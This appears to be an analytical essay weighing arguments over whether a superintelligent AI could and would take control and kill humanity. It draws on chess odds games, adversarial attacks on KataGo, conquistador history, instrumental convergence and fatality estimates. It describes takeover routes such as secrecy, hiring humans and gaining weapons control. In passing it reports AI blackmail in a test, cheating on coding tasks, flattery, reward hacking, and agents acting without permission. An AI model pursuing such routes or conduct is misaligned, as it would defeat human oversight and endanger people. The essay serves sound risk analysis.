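This works only for a side that can survive losing nearly half the contests. An AI plotting in secret may not survive a single loss, in which case each further action makes it more likely to fail. If it has a 99 per cent chance of escaping notice each time it acts, its chance of getting through 200 actions unnoticed is about 13 per cent. So a small advantage is much more dangerous in an AI that competes openly, with human permission, than in one that has to hide.

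### Chess with missing pieces

Chess is a better model of a struggle with AI when the stronger player gives odds by starting without some pieces. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, a free program that learned chess by playing against itself, have trained versions of it to play this way.

Their results suggest that skill can make up for a surprisingly large handicap. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a match in which Leela played without a rook against strong human players, who had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports an earlier match in which Leela gave a grandmaster a knight. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) describes three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess. Leela Chess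 Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the project offered $300 to the first strong player who could beat Leela over 30 games when Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. Several grandmasters tried, and only Jeffery Xiong succeeded.

| What Leela gave up | Opponent | Human's starting time | Leela's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 15 minutes | 83% |
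| Knight | Nakamura | a few minutes | 88% |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes | 68% |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | mostly 3 minutes | 75% |
| Rook | Jerusalem players, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes | 71% |
| Queen, for a knight | Xiong | 3 minutes | 41% |
| Queen | Nakamura | under 3 minutes | 50% |

The time each human had matters as much as the missing piece. With a rook missing, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in the three-minute games and 2321 in the 90-minute ones. In ordinary chess, a player with that lead of nearly 600 rating points would expect to score about 97 per cent. Leela Chess Zero estimates that in slow games a player rated about 2400 could hold Leela to an even score with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 could do so with an extra knight. Both would be very good players, but neither would have any real chance from an equal start.

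Humans who won usually did so by simplifying the position, since an even trade of pieces puts the side with more material further ahead in proportion. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the project, explains that Leela avoids even trades because being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4. It keeps the position complicated and waits for mistakes. In Jerusalem, nobody who started a rook ahead beat it while playing below 97 per cent accuracy, as measured by a chess program.

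*When do brains beat brawn in chess?* reports an older and more comforting result. Its author, an amateur rated about 1100, beat Stockfish with a head start in material, though it took about 50 games. But nobody had designed Stockfish to play from behind against a human. Leela's developers trained it against programs that imitate human players, so it learned which traps people fall into. Anyone who took Stockfish's losses as a limit on what skill could do would have been wrong within a couple of years.

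Skill still has limits. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess reported beating Leela after about nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* also says its statistics may overstate Leela's strength, since people who win easily tend to stop or choose a harder setting.

Chess also differs from an AI takeover in two important ways. Leela's developers could improve it after every defeat, and by December 2025 the odds versions had played more than a million games. An AI that failed to take over might not get another try. Leela's human opponents also aren't allowed to unplug it when they are losing. One commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* observed that an AI that relies on humans for its servers would find it "hard to outthink a missile headed for your server farm".

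### The blind spot in KataGo

In chess, a cleverer player can beat one with more material. But a much weaker player has beaten a superhuman one at Go, a board game in which players surround each other's stones to capture them.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. The training used about 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's. The new program won 97 per cent of its games, even when KataGo searched far enough ahead to play much better than any human.

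The attacker did this by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detects the threat only one move before it loses the stones. Searching further ahead helps KataGo a little, but the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions before every move.

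The attacker beats KataGo but is a terrible Go player that loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat. A single scale of ability can't rank the three. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top KataGo program more than 90 per cent of the time without a computer's help. He won even after giving it nine free stones, a lead that would almost always be enough for a professional to win.

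KataGo's developers then added examples of the trap to its training, and the original attacker stopped winning. After further training of its own, it won 47 per cent of games against the improved version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, went on to test three defences:

- KataGo's developers kept adding examples by hand. One new attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91 per cent of games with an entirely different trick. Another used a larger ring to win 56 per cent against the May 2024 version, which was searching 65,536 positions a move.
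- The researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to defend them. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing, won 81 per cent of its games.
- They replaced the type of neural network that KataGo uses. The new program reached professional strength and fell for the ring as well.

An AI that far exceeds us in general could therefore still have a weakness that we could use. But Go players had used KataGo since 2019 without anyone being known to have exploited its weakness. To find it, the researchers needed another program, a copy of KataGo for it to practise on, and an opponent that stayed the same between games. An AI company has copies of its own model and could search for weaknesses in the same way before releasing it. Humans fighting a system that had escaped and was still learning would have a much harder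 time.

The result gives some support to another of Lee's arguments. He points out that if you play chess against a program, you can run your own copy and play its moves, which should give you about an even chance. So he thinks we should ask whether the best AI would be much cleverer than "humans advised by the second-best AI". In Go, a cheaper program with a narrow purpose beat the best one. But an adviser helps only if it is willing to, and equally good advice doesn't guarantee equal results when attacking is easier than defending, as when releasing a virus is easier than vaccinating everyone.

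A weaker side can also take away its opponent's options. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied programs that had learned small games, mainly simplified kinds of poker, by playing against themselves. An attacker then removed some of the actions available to them. In the largest version of one poker game, well-chosen removals gave the attacker 4.8 times the advantage of random ones, and more training didn't help the programs recover. A superintelligence would be better than these tiny programs at finding substitutes for lost actions, but the result still supports choosing carefully which kinds of access an AI gets, not just reducing the number.

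### Conquerors with small armies

Small groups have sometimes taken over much larger societies. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three cases from the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire, Francisco Pizarro conquered the Incas, and the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque captured ports that controlled much of the trade in the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo used these cases to argue that a group need not be stronger than everyone else combined to take over. He warned that he was not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had since read some history books and his overall view had not changed.

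Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Cortés had more help than the popular story suggests. Kokotajlo puts his force for the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521 at about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, so roughly one per cent of it was Spanish. The Aztecs had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors.

Historians such as Matthew Restall, in "Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest" (2003), give those allies much of the credit, along with disease. Smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population, including an emperor in 1520. The Incas had just been through an epidemic and a civil war when Pizarro captured their ruler. Kokotajlo has correctly replied that disease gave Afonso no such help, but Afonso took ports rather than empires. He lost Goa within months of first capturing it and had to retake it, and he failed to take Aden.

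We also hear more about the expeditions that succeeded, but an estimate of how often small forces win has to include the failures. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, four of whom are known to have made it back to Spanish territory. Even Cortés lost hundreds of men when the Aztecs drove him out of their capital in 1520, and he might have lost everything if the city of Tlaxcala had not sheltered him.

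The conquests are weak evidence about intelligence, because the Spaniards were no cleverer than the people they defeated. They had steel, horses, ships and experience of earlier conquests, which fits the critics' view that power comes from tools and the society behind them. But the conquests also undermine the comfort Lee takes in our material advantage. The Aztecs had far more people, land and food than Cortés, and he won because many of their neighbours hated them enough to join him. Those neighbours expected to gain from the alliance, but the Spaniards later broke the treaties and ruled them as well.

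An AI might gain power by making itself useful to one side in a human conflict, without having to persuade humanity to surrender. A government that feared losing a war might give an AI control of its weapons, even if its own engineers had doubts about the system. The government might miss the danger because it thought of the AI as equipment, whereas Cortés's allies could see that he was a foreigner with an army.

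### What thinking cannot speed up

Many things would still take time for an AI with willing helpers. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and could then design new forms of life. Lee replies that living things are too complicated to predict by thought alone, so even the cleverest designer has to run experiments and will often be surprised. He notes that Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point elsewhere in the book when they argue that no amount of cleverness would let anyone predict the specific results of evolution.

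How much this limits an AI depends on what kind of delay it faces. Imagine a research project that takes humans ten years. They spend six years thinking and four years running 20 experiments, one after another, each taking about ten weeks. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster does the thinking in about two days, but the experiments still take four years. If the AI is also better at choosing experiments and needs only five, they take about a year. If those five don't depend on one another's results, it can run them at the same time and finish in about ten weeks. Thinking even faster would save at most two more days, whereas better judgement and more laboratories together save nearly four years.

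The last version assumes that the AI has five laboratories and that good judgement can replace three quarters of the experiments. Lee would doubt the second assumption in biology, but it is more plausible in software, where a test may take seconds and an AI can run thousands at once.

Some information can't be deduced. No amount of reasoning about physics will reveal where a particular nuclear submarine is today. Someone has to detect it, or find a person who knows and get them to talk. The same is true of a general's secret orders.

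People who worry about takeover reply that an AI could pay or persuade humans to do the slow physical work and supply the missing facts. It could also attempt many projects at once and abandon those that fail. Grace doubts that an AI could get money so easily, since its earnings would normally go to its owner. But an AI that could steal or raise money could hire any of the many factories and laboratories that make things to order.

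The English East India Company shows how much power paid help can bring. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indians, and ruled much of India. It had turned money into control where its rivals were divided and no government could restrain it. It never ruled anything in Britain, which was far richer than the Company, and in 1858 the British government took over its territories by passing a law.

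An AI that hired people would also risk being exposed by them. Most workers on the Manhattan Project didn't know they were helping to build an atomic bomb, so many people can work on a project without understanding its purpose. But the Soviet Union had spies among the few who did understand, and an AI would have to keep its secret without a government to guard the site. Running many projects at once would make secrecy harder, because each one adds people who might talk.

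### When an advantage turns into control

Some abilities let an AI use things that already exist. An AI that breaks into computers can use machines other people built, and one that persuades a general can use an army somebody else trained. These abilities can lead to control quickly because the AI doesn't have to make anything. Designing a new weapon takes longer, since the AI has to wait for experiments and find somewhere to build it. But control that depends on persuasion lasts only while people keep obeying, and the general could change his mind.

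The same AI could succeed or fail depending on where it starts. If it runs in a single company's data centre, its owners know that it is hostile, and hospitals and power stations can manage without it, then the humans are like a chess player with an extra queen and plenty of time, who only has to avoid a blunder. If it instead runs the supply lines and drones of several rival states, and each government is afraid to switch its copy off before the others do, then it already controls many of the resources it needs to win, and its opponents are as divided as Cortés's were.

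Leela's results show that a larger lead in ability can make up for a worse start, but nobody knows how much extra ability it would take to offset a given disadvantage outside chess. Grace similarly writes that AI systems that together were only slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. Walsh and Lee have good reasons to doubt a quick takeover by an AI that is somewhat cleverer than we are and starts with little access. Those reasons get weaker as the lead grows and as people connect AI to more of the things they depend on.

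## What the capability to take control leaves open

Suppose someone builds an AI that could beat humanity in a conflict and keep what it won. That would settle the first two of the four steps, but the AI would still have to try to take control (T), and its success would have to kill everyone (D).

### Armies that could stage a coup

In many countries the army could overthrow the government within days because nobody else has comparable weapons, but most armies never try. India and Pakistan formed their armies in 1947 by dividing the British Indian Army between them. Pakistan's generals have seized power three times, in 1958, 1977 and 1999, while India's never have. The two armies began with the same training and traditions, and each was strong enough to remove a civilian government, so strength can't explain the difference.

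The comparison with armies is a good warning against treating capability as intent. It also shows how societies live with a force they need but could not resist. They take precautions even with armies they trust: parliaments control military budgets, presidents move popular generals between posts, and some states keep a separate national guard.

The comparison with a general who could stage a coup but doesn't is less convincing as a reason to relax about AI. The general may think that a coup is wrong or be content with his position. He may also fear that his officers won't follow him and that he will end up in prison. An AI that was sure to win would have no such fear, and whether it had anything like the general's conscience or contentment would depend on its training.

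A coup also takes many people, and any of them can refuse or warn the government. Copies of one model would mostly share its inclinations, so they might all join or all refuse. The world is also likely to contain many different models. If 30 of them each had an independent 3 per cent chance of trying to take control, the chance that at least one tried would be about 60 per cent.

On the other hand, developers can shape an AI far more than a government can shape its generals, and they can run the same test on it a thousand times with small changes. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) makes a similar point about evolution, which Yudkowsky and Soares use as an analogy for training. Evolution favoured survival and reproduction but produced creatures that crave ice cream. However, no engineer could pause the process, check its progress and make changes.

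### Why almost any goal might lead to control

The usual reason for expecting an AI to try to take control comes from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that a very intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, and that agents with very different final goals would still pursue many of the same intermediate goals. An AI that calculates digits of pi and an AI that makes paper clips could both do more with extra computers, and neither could continue if somebody switched it off. The second claim is called instrumental convergence. If it is right, we can expect an AI to seek power even if we don't know its final goal, because control of the world would help it achieve nearly any goal.

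The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that power might well be useful to an AI, but denies that the AI would therefore pursue it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he observes that a billion dollars would help him, yet he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he would rather keep the time it would take and he might well fail. Similarly, an AI that only wanted to bring you milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and gather resources, since that would delay the milk.

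Gallow then supposed that an AI's desires were picked at random from all possible desires. He found that the AI would tend to favour plans that leave less to chance, keep its present desires, and make choices that give it more choices later. The last tendency seems most like seeking power. For example, suppose an AI with random desires can take a prize today, which ends the game, or wait for one of nine other prizes on later days. Today's prize will be its favourite only one time in ten, so it will usually wait.

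But Gallow doubts that this tendency leads to extinction. An AI might face fewer choices in a world without people, because other agents keep forcing decisions on it. A tendency can also be real but make little difference. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but are unlikely to choose either. He concludes that the tendencies he found "at best weakly support" Bostrom's fear.

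Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that Bostrom's followers need a stronger claim than they usually defend. They must show that many kinds of AI would pursue power so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Thorstad says, as an example, that he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

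Thorstad's example of the bank robber is harder to answer than Gallow's, because the robber stays at home even though he is sure to succeed. The prospect of failure puts Gallow off becoming a billionaire, but an AI that could certainly take control wouldn't have that worry.

Some researchers have tried to prove that AI systems will seek power. The best-known attempt, "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021) by Alexander Turner and colleagues, relies on counting possible preferences. In a simplified version, an AI can end up in one of four situations, one of which is being switched off. There are 24 ways to rank the four from best to worst, and being switched off comes first in only six. In the other 18, or three quarters of the rankings, the AI would avoid being switched off.

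Thorstad replies with a thought experiment he calls Dreamland, which replaces the switched-off state with a hundred harmless ones where the AI counts sheep and can never leave. Dreamland then makes up 100 of the 103 possible states, so by the same method of counting, nearly every AI would choose to go there. Either developers have an easy way to make AI safe, or counting states is a poor guide to what an AI will do, because a clever AI would see that the hundred states are much alike. Thorstad adds that the number of crimes he could commit against an old lady who wants to cross the road has very little effect on whether he helps her across.

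*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. Tarsney agrees with them that instrumental convergence often predicts little. If an AI can have either money or fame, we can't say which gives it more power until we know what it wants. But Tarsney finds that the idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. That makes sense, because an agent that can have everything doesn't need to choose between kinds of power.

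An AI that could take control is the kind of agent for which Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is most informative. So if we conclude that an AI could take control, we should also think it more likely that it would try. How much more likely depends on whether the AI would have scruples like Thorstad's.

### Scruples, patience and ambition

Thorstad thinks that training on human writing makes such scruples likely. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that was told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gave everyone tumours so that it could test drugs on them. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which refused and explained that the aim was to relieve suffering. This shows that the model understood the objection, but it is weak evidence of how a model would act. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also recognised that they might not have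 permission, but carried on. What such incidents show about motives is disputed. Still, Thorstad argues that no known case of an AI learning the wrong goal comes close to a willingness to disempower humanity.

He also observes that very few people want to rule the world, and not only because they expect to fail. Yudkowsky's answer, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), is that nobody has ever offered your unambitious friend the universe, so the friend's quiet life doesn't show that he would turn it down. A few people have had the chance to rule a country. George Washington commanded a victorious army in 1783 and went home to his farm, while Napoleon made himself emperor.

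Grace doubts that an AI would need to be ambitious. A player who mainly wants to win her current timed chess game has no reason to spend the afternoon raising money for better chess training. People rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so companies may have little reason to build AIs that do. Grace also thinks an AI could be good at making Walmart profitable without looking for every possible way to increase its profits. She adds that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

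Yudkowsky expects the market to push the other way. He thinks that if OpenAI built an AI that went to live in the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want systems that can cure cancer, and he doubts an easy-going one could. Both are probably right about part of the market. Many customers want a dependable assistant, but the AI most likely to be capable of taking control would come from the companies trying to solve the hardest problems.

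### From control to death

A general who seizes a country still needs its farmers, engineers and taxpayers, so he has good reason to keep most people alive. An AI that could run its own power stations and factories would not need those people.

Soares's view that we would die "as a side effect" doesn't require the AI to hate anyone. He and Yudkowsky explain why in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of their book's online supplement. In their scenario, the AI begins on Earth, where it can use the oceans to cool its computers and the rest of the planet as raw material. Later it surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, and the Earth goes dark. People would die of heat, cold or hunger as a result of this construction, much as ants die when builders pour a foundation. The AI might also kill us more deliberately, because people who have built one superintelligence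 could build a rival to it.

Much of the difficulty RAND found in killing everyone would not apply on this account, because an AI that already had control would not need to hide or hurry.

There are three main reasons to think we might survive anyway. The first is that sparing us would take very little of an AI's resources. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month, and would use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

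Yudkowsky and Soares accept that keeping humans alive would take only a small share of an AI's resources, but think the AI would still need a reason to do it. Most people could easily keep 41 stones in the house, but almost nobody does. Yudkowsky compares the Earth's share of sunlight to $77 out of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, who will not send you $77 just because he can afford it. Greenblatt agrees that if an AI had all the power and no reason to keep humans alive, everyone would die. But he thinks a very weak reason could be enough, because keeping them alive would take so few resources.

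### Whether we could trade with it

Trade could provide a reason. According to the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. *On comparative advantage and AGI* describes a tool that Seb Krier of Google DeepMind built to show how the law would apply to people working alongside more capable AIs.

In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each want 30 sausages and 30 buns. Working alone, the efficient country needs 26 hours and the inefficient one needs 50. If the efficient country makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 of the other's sausages, it needs 25 hours and the other country needs 45.

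But the law doesn't guarantee that the weaker party will earn enough to live on. Suppose a woman's work is worth $10 a day to an AI, and the land and energy needed to feed her would earn the AI $20 a day if it used them for computers. She would still be better off working than idle, but she couldn't outbid the AI for the land and energy. Horses were in this position after cars arrived, when their work was no longer worth the price of their hay. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that the theory assumes each party owns itself and can choose to be left alone. An AI that had taken control could take the land. Trade might help protect people from losing control while they still had property and the means to defend it, but it wouldn't help them survive afterwards.

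### Whether it might care a little

Greenblatt's main hope is that the AI would care about us slightly, either because of its training or because other powerful beings, such as aliens, might reward it for keeping us alive. He puts the chance that it would have at least a small motive to keep us alive at about 85 per cent. He also sees about a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough, for instance because several AIs were racing one another. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about a 70 per cent chance that we would survive the expansion for this reason.

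Yudkowsky and Soares object in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that caring in the right way is a narrow target. An AI that liked humans might edit them to suit its taste, as a kind human might remove painful parasites from nature. It might put digital copies of our brains into a simulation where the first person to master the system becomes dictator forever. It might also count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematode worms, because they outnumber us.

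Grace is more hopeful about what training can do. Yudkowsky has argued that if we left one thing out of an AI's values, such as the dislike of boredom, the future could be terrible. Grace compares this to saying that human faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose, but programs that learn from millions of photographs almost never do. Her comparison is a good answer to the fear that an AI would learn a badly distorted version of our values, but a weaker answer to the fear that it would understand our values very well and not share them.

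Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people alive at the time would die on average, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25 per cent. He attributes 15 of those 25 percentage points to the AIs' expansion, about 5 to killing during the takeover, and about 4 to an active wish to kill or remake people. He describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

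His result depends heavily on the 85 per cent. A reader who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions put the chance of the AI caring even a little at 10 to 15 per cent at most, which would cut the 70 per cent chance of being spared to about 10 per cent. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin thinks a middling death toll is less likely than either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares call extinction "overwhelmingly more likely" in *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*. But they compare their book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison, and they don't claim complete certainty.

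If Greenblatt is right, predictions of extinction require a high chance of takeover. Someone who accepted both his 25 per cent and Hubinger's 10 per cent would have to put the chance of takeover within a decade at 40 per cent, unless misuse accounted for some of Hubinger's figure.

### Whether everyone has to die

In "The Precipice" (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is one example, and another is a world in which people survive but can never again decide their own future. By this definition, even if a critic showed that every proposed way for AI to kill us would fail, the existential risk from AI could still be high.

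But not every loss of power would be an existential catastrophe. On Ord's definition, the loss would have to be permanent and deprive us of most of what we could have become. People who let an AI run the electricity grid and can take it back have given up some power without losing their future. Thorstad cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes several meanings of disempowerment and argues that some could fall well short of catastrophe.

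Critics can reply that this changes the claim. Coxon and Hubinger both warned of AI killing us all, and Yudkowsky and Soares put "Everyone Dies" on the cover of their book. A mother who heard these warnings was afraid that her children would die. If she asks how that would happen and is told that they might survive under machine rule, she has a right to point out the change.

This complaint is fair against anyone who gives a probability of extinction and then defends it with arguments about disempowerment, but not against Carlsmith, who wrote about disempowerment from the start, or Greenblatt, who gives a separate estimate for extinction. Greenblatt thinks the difference between extinction and disempowerment should have little effect on what people do, because even a takeover that spared everyone would disempower humanity and probably make the future much worse. That may be true for AI policy,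 but the public should still know which outcome a probability refers to, because many people would see a great difference between their children living under machine rule and their children dying.

### Losing control without a fight

All of this assumes that an AI tries to take control. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) that humanity could lose control even if no AI tried to seize it.

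According to one argument, governments and companies pay attention to ordinary people partly because they need us to work, pay taxes, buy things and fight wars. Workers can strike, taxpayers can revolt and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI did most of the work and the fighting, these threats would have little effect. States that live on oil money give some idea of the result, since many depend little on taxing their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

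Each step toward losing control to AI could be sensible. A bank lets an AI approve loans because it makes fewer mistakes than the staff, and a ministry lets another draft its rules because it is faster. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't. The richest firms then pay for lobbying that removes the remaining requirements for human approval, while AI systems produce much of the news that voters rely on. By the time people object, they may have little to bargain with except their votes.

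The comparisons with a coup and a hostile insider don't cover this danger because both involve an enemy. Here, a security team could examine every AI in the country and find that each had done what its owner asked. The four-step formula also leaves the danger out, because it could exist even if T, the chance that an AI would try to take control, were zero. Asking whether AI could take control is too narrow as well, because people hand over control before it occurs to them to resist. Such a handover could lead to deaths, as in Critch and Tsimerman's story about farmland being given over to solar panels, but humanity could also lose its say without anyone dying.

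One objection is that people would still own the AIs. If a few shareholders and officials ended up running everything, most people would be powerless, but the rulers would be human. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that competition would push the owners to hand over decisions too, since an owner who insisted on understanding every choice would lose to one who didn't. That is plausible for companies in a highly competitive market, but less so for governments, which can make rules that bind all the competitors. A slow change also gives people time to notice it and vote for such rules, though they would have to do so while employers and armies still need people.

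## The charge that the argument cannot be tested

Critics who call the case for an AI takeover unfalsifiable may be making either of two complaints. The complaint about methods is that if a superintelligence would win by means no human can imagine, then showing that a virus or nanomachine would not work is never evidence against the case. The complaint about motives is that if a dangerous AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win, then good behaviour is never evidence against the case either. Of the four steps, the first complaint concerns whether an AI could take control (C), and the second concerns whether it would try (T). People often conflate the two, but answering one does not answer the other.

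### Methods that nobody can imagine

Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told CNN that scientific claims need falsifiability "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". In the same CNN report, which Scripps News carried, Soares and others argued that an AI able to improve itself would find strategies humans can't imagine. Toby Walsh, in his CNA commentary, calls this an "annoying catch-22" because we would have to be superintelligent ourselves to know what a superintelligence could do. He compares it to asking the family dog to imagine thermonuclear war.

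Walsh's example of the dog supports Soares more than Walsh may have intended, since thermonuclear war is possible and would kill the dog. But there are also countless disasters that the dog can't imagine and that will never happen.

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed falsifiability in the 1930s as a way to tell science from other kinds of thinking. He held that a scientific theory has to rule something out. Einstein's theory of gravity implied that starlight would bend by a certain amount as it passed the Sun, and the astronomers who measured it during the 1919 eclipse could have found that it didn't. Popper contrasted this with the psychology of Alfred Adler, who traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority. Adler could explain that a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it needed to prove he dared to commit a crime, and that a man who jumps in to save the child needed to prove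 he dared to attempt a rescue. Because Adler could explain both men equally well afterwards, he could not have predicted what either would do.

Popper also pointed out that no observation can refute a bare claim of existence. If someone says that a white raven exists somewhere, a thousand black ravens won't refute it, because the white one could be somewhere no one has looked. "There is some method by which a superintelligence could beat us" has the same form. Researchers can rule out diamond nanomachines and nuclear war, and there will still be methods they haven't examined. RAND's team avoided the problem by testing the opposite claim, which a single good example could refute.

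So Khlaaf is right about the logic. But Popper didn't think a claim had to be false or meaningless just because nobody could test it. Philosophers argued for more than 2,000 years that matter consists of atoms before anyone could test it, and they were right.

Soares can also count refuted methods as evidence. Suppose someone gives a 40 per cent chance that a superintelligence could take control, with 10 points for methods that people have described and 30 for methods that nobody has thought of. If researchers showed that every described method would fail, the estimate should fall to about 33 per cent, because 30 is a third of the 90 points that remain. It should fall further if the methods failed for a reason that would probably affect the unknown ones too, such as the difficulty of hiding a large project. Someone who puts all 40 points on unknown methods and denies that they share any obstacles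 with the known ones would never have to lower the estimate, and Khlaaf's complaint applies fully to that person.

Soares's case depends on the claim that an AI would be far better than us at strategy, research and deception, not on a list of methods. People can test systems for those abilities without knowing how an AI would use them. Khlaaf and Xing would have to accept such tests as evidence about the danger, even if nobody produced the chain of physical events that Xing wants. Soares would have to accept that the tests count against his case if systems do poorly on them, and he couldn't appeal to abilities that no test can detect.

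### A theory of motives that fits everything

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu make the complaint about motives most fully in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and they open by noting that critics think their work will destroy the world. The company gives them a financial reason to find the danger unconvincing. But Barnett made much the same complaint publicly before the company existed, and whether the argument is right doesn't depend on who makes it.

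They criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that today's training methods would give a superintelligence strange goals, which it would pursue at our expense. They ask for a theory that also predicts something about the weaker systems people can study now, and argue that a theory without such predictions is "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for proof that an unfriendly superintelligence already exists.

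Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence from current systems. Their book's online supplement lists six kinds of bad behaviour, including blackmail by a Claude model in a test, cheating by a model on programming tasks, and absurd flattery by ChatGPT after an update. They think we should expect this if AIs have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and flattery are very human, so the list fits a theory of human-like drives better. They add that such behaviour is rare, and that millions of people use AI every day without catching it plotting to kill anyone.

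Yudkowsky and Soares give good behaviour much less weight. They argue that a company keeps training its chatbot until it says it is friendly, so its saying so is little evidence of what it wants. Barnett and colleagues answer with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. She might be generous, or planning to poison everyone. Many goals could lead a person to share food, and most of them may not be kind. But without specific evidence that she wants to kill her colleagues, they have no reason to take the idea seriously.

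The example works partly because we know so much about coworkers. People have shared food at work countless times and have almost never poisoned it, so we start with very little suspicion, and an offer of cookies gives us little reason for more. We have no such record for superintelligences. The forum essay *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* makes a similar point about the whole dispute. It agrees with Barnett and colleagues about the lack of testable predictions, but attributes most of the disagreement to the probability people start with. People who start from the history of other technologies expect developers to make AI safe as they go along, while people who start from the idea of building an agent more powerful than all of us expect trouble and want proof of safety.

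The cookies also differ from an AI's good behaviour because a poisoner could carry out her plan today. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line reply, points out that no existing AI could take over or survive without humans, so even one that wanted to would gain nothing by trying. Axios cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for a similar judgement, that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. Good behaviour now therefore doesn't show what an AI would do if it could take over. S.K. adds that the leading models can probably tell when someone is testing them.

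This answers the claim that we should already have caught AIs plotting to kill us. People who fear a superintelligence and people who don't can both expect today's systems to leave humanity alone. But accepting this answer also means conceding a good deal to Barnett and colleagues, because when both sides expect the same behavior, seeing it isn't evidence for either side over the other.

### Explanations after the fact

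Barnett and colleagues also object that Yudkowsky and Soares, who were writing about the danger long before language models existed, predicted neither these models nor how easy it would be to make such capable systems behave in a friendly way. When the evidence came in, Yudkowsky and Soares said it had been compatible with their theory all along. Barnett and colleagues think that either the two reinterpreted their old claims or the claims had always been vague enough to fit anything.

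Some defenders give Yudkowsky and MIRI credit for foreseeing that AIs would find unintended ways to score well, which researchers call reward hacking. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues disputes this, arguing that researchers had seen reward hacking in the 1990s, before MIRI existed, and that anyone who knew the field could have predicted more of it. In 1998, for example, two researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer but forgot to penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward on every lap.

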